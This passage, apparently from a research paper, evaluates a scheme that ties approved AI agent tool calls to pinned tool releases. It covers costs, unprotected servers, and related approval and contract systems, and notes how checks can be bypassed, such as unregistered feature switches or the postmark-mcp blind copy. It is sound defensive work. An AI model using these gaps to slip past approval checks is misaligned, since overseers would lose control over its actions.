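Exact pinning was just as safe, though, and needs no profiles. It required three extra approvals in this experiment. Profiles would save fewer approvals if most waiting calls omitted `private`, and more if most set it explicitly, so the experiment can't show how much time a company would save. A company with few waiting calls could refuse them after an update and have the model write them again. Each profile takes skilled work to write and review, so profiles make more sense for a heavily used tool whose calls often wait a long time.

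ETDI, the scheme for signed tool definitions, would not distinguish between these two calls, because it applies its rules to whole versions.

### Running cost

On a single machine, attaching the credential took about 0.03 milliseconds and the last check typically took 0.32 milliseconds, delays most users would not notice. On three cloud machines that shared a registry of releases and calls in progress, calls sent one at a time took about 10 milliseconds longer at the median. With 32 requests at once, that system handled 62.7% as many requests per second as an unprotected one.

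These figures leave out source code analysis, which happens once per release before any call can use that release. They also leave out reviewers' time, which is probably the main expense. If the registry fails, new calls have to wait because the gateway can't confirm which releases they may use.

The hidden credential had little effect on the models. In tests with GPT, Nova Lite and Gemini Flash Lite, 203 of 300 prompts led to an acceptable call with the scheme and 201 without it.

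### Servers that the scheme can't cover

The operator has to make every request pass through the gateway and place the last check where nothing can bypass it. A company can do this for servers it runs, but a client connecting to someone else's hosted server usually can't, because that server's operator decides which copy receives each request and may keep the code private.

A tool's source code may not match the program that runs, as happened with postmark-mcp, so the scheme relies on a trusted statement that a package came from the analysed source. Reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical package, would provide stronger evidence.

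The operator also has to register every setting and outside service that can change a call's effect. If they forget a feature switch, somebody could flip it without creating a new release in the registry, and waiting calls would run with the new behaviour. Remote services are harder to register, because the operator has nothing to record if the provider offers no version number.

A client without a tool's source code can compare the tool's replies over time. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record a trusted tool's replies to a set of test calls, later repeat a secret selection of those calls, and compare the replies after removing details such as timestamps. They followed 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers this way for eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different replies even though the servers' versions were pinned, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled.

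This method can detect some changes on hosted servers, but not effects that leave the reply unchanged, such as the blind copy in postmark-mcp.

### Approving any implementation that meets a contract

Kim and Kang describe a more permissive alternative, in which the user could approve in advance any future implementation that meets a complete effect contract, instead of naming a successor. The call for `project-x` could then run on any release that creates the repository in the right account and keeps it private. In the experiment with the late certificate, the three waiting calls would have run on 1.5.0 instead of having to be replaced.

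This policy suits people who care only about a call's result, but the contract has to include everything they care about. Suppose a future release creates a private repository and also sends its name to an error-reporting company. A contract that limits only the repository's visibility would allow this. Under the stricter policy, the release could run the waiting call only if somebody had already chosen that release as the successor, though a careless reviewer could have done so.

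*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also allows a more flexible approach, which checks permission when an effect becomes permanent. Any complete and current approval for that exact effect is enough, even if it arrived after the model prepared the request. But the service can't combine parts of different approvals. For example, if a support ticket is now at version 8, an active approval for version 7 and a withdrawn approval for version 8 don't permit the change, either separately or together.

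*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, an ICML workshop paper, similarly treats an approval as a contract about effects, and lists default arguments among the reasons a call can do something other than what was approved. Its system, EffectGuard, gets its evidence from dry runs of risky actions instead of from a profile.

A contract also needs reliable evidence of what the implementation does. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) checks each call against a stored contract that covers the tool's name, version, permitted arguments and declared side effects. It flagged all 35 unsafe calls in an artificial benchmark and blocked none of the ten safe ones, but every unsafe call contained a visible mismatch, such as the wrong tool name or a missing permission.

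The system doesn't compare a contract with the running code, and Gupta treats it as a separate problem when a server changes its behaviour but not its declarations. If a company used the system for `create_repository`, a name-only call would pass every check before and after a rollback to 1.3.0, because the arguments are valid under either release and "write" correctly describes creating a private or a public repository.
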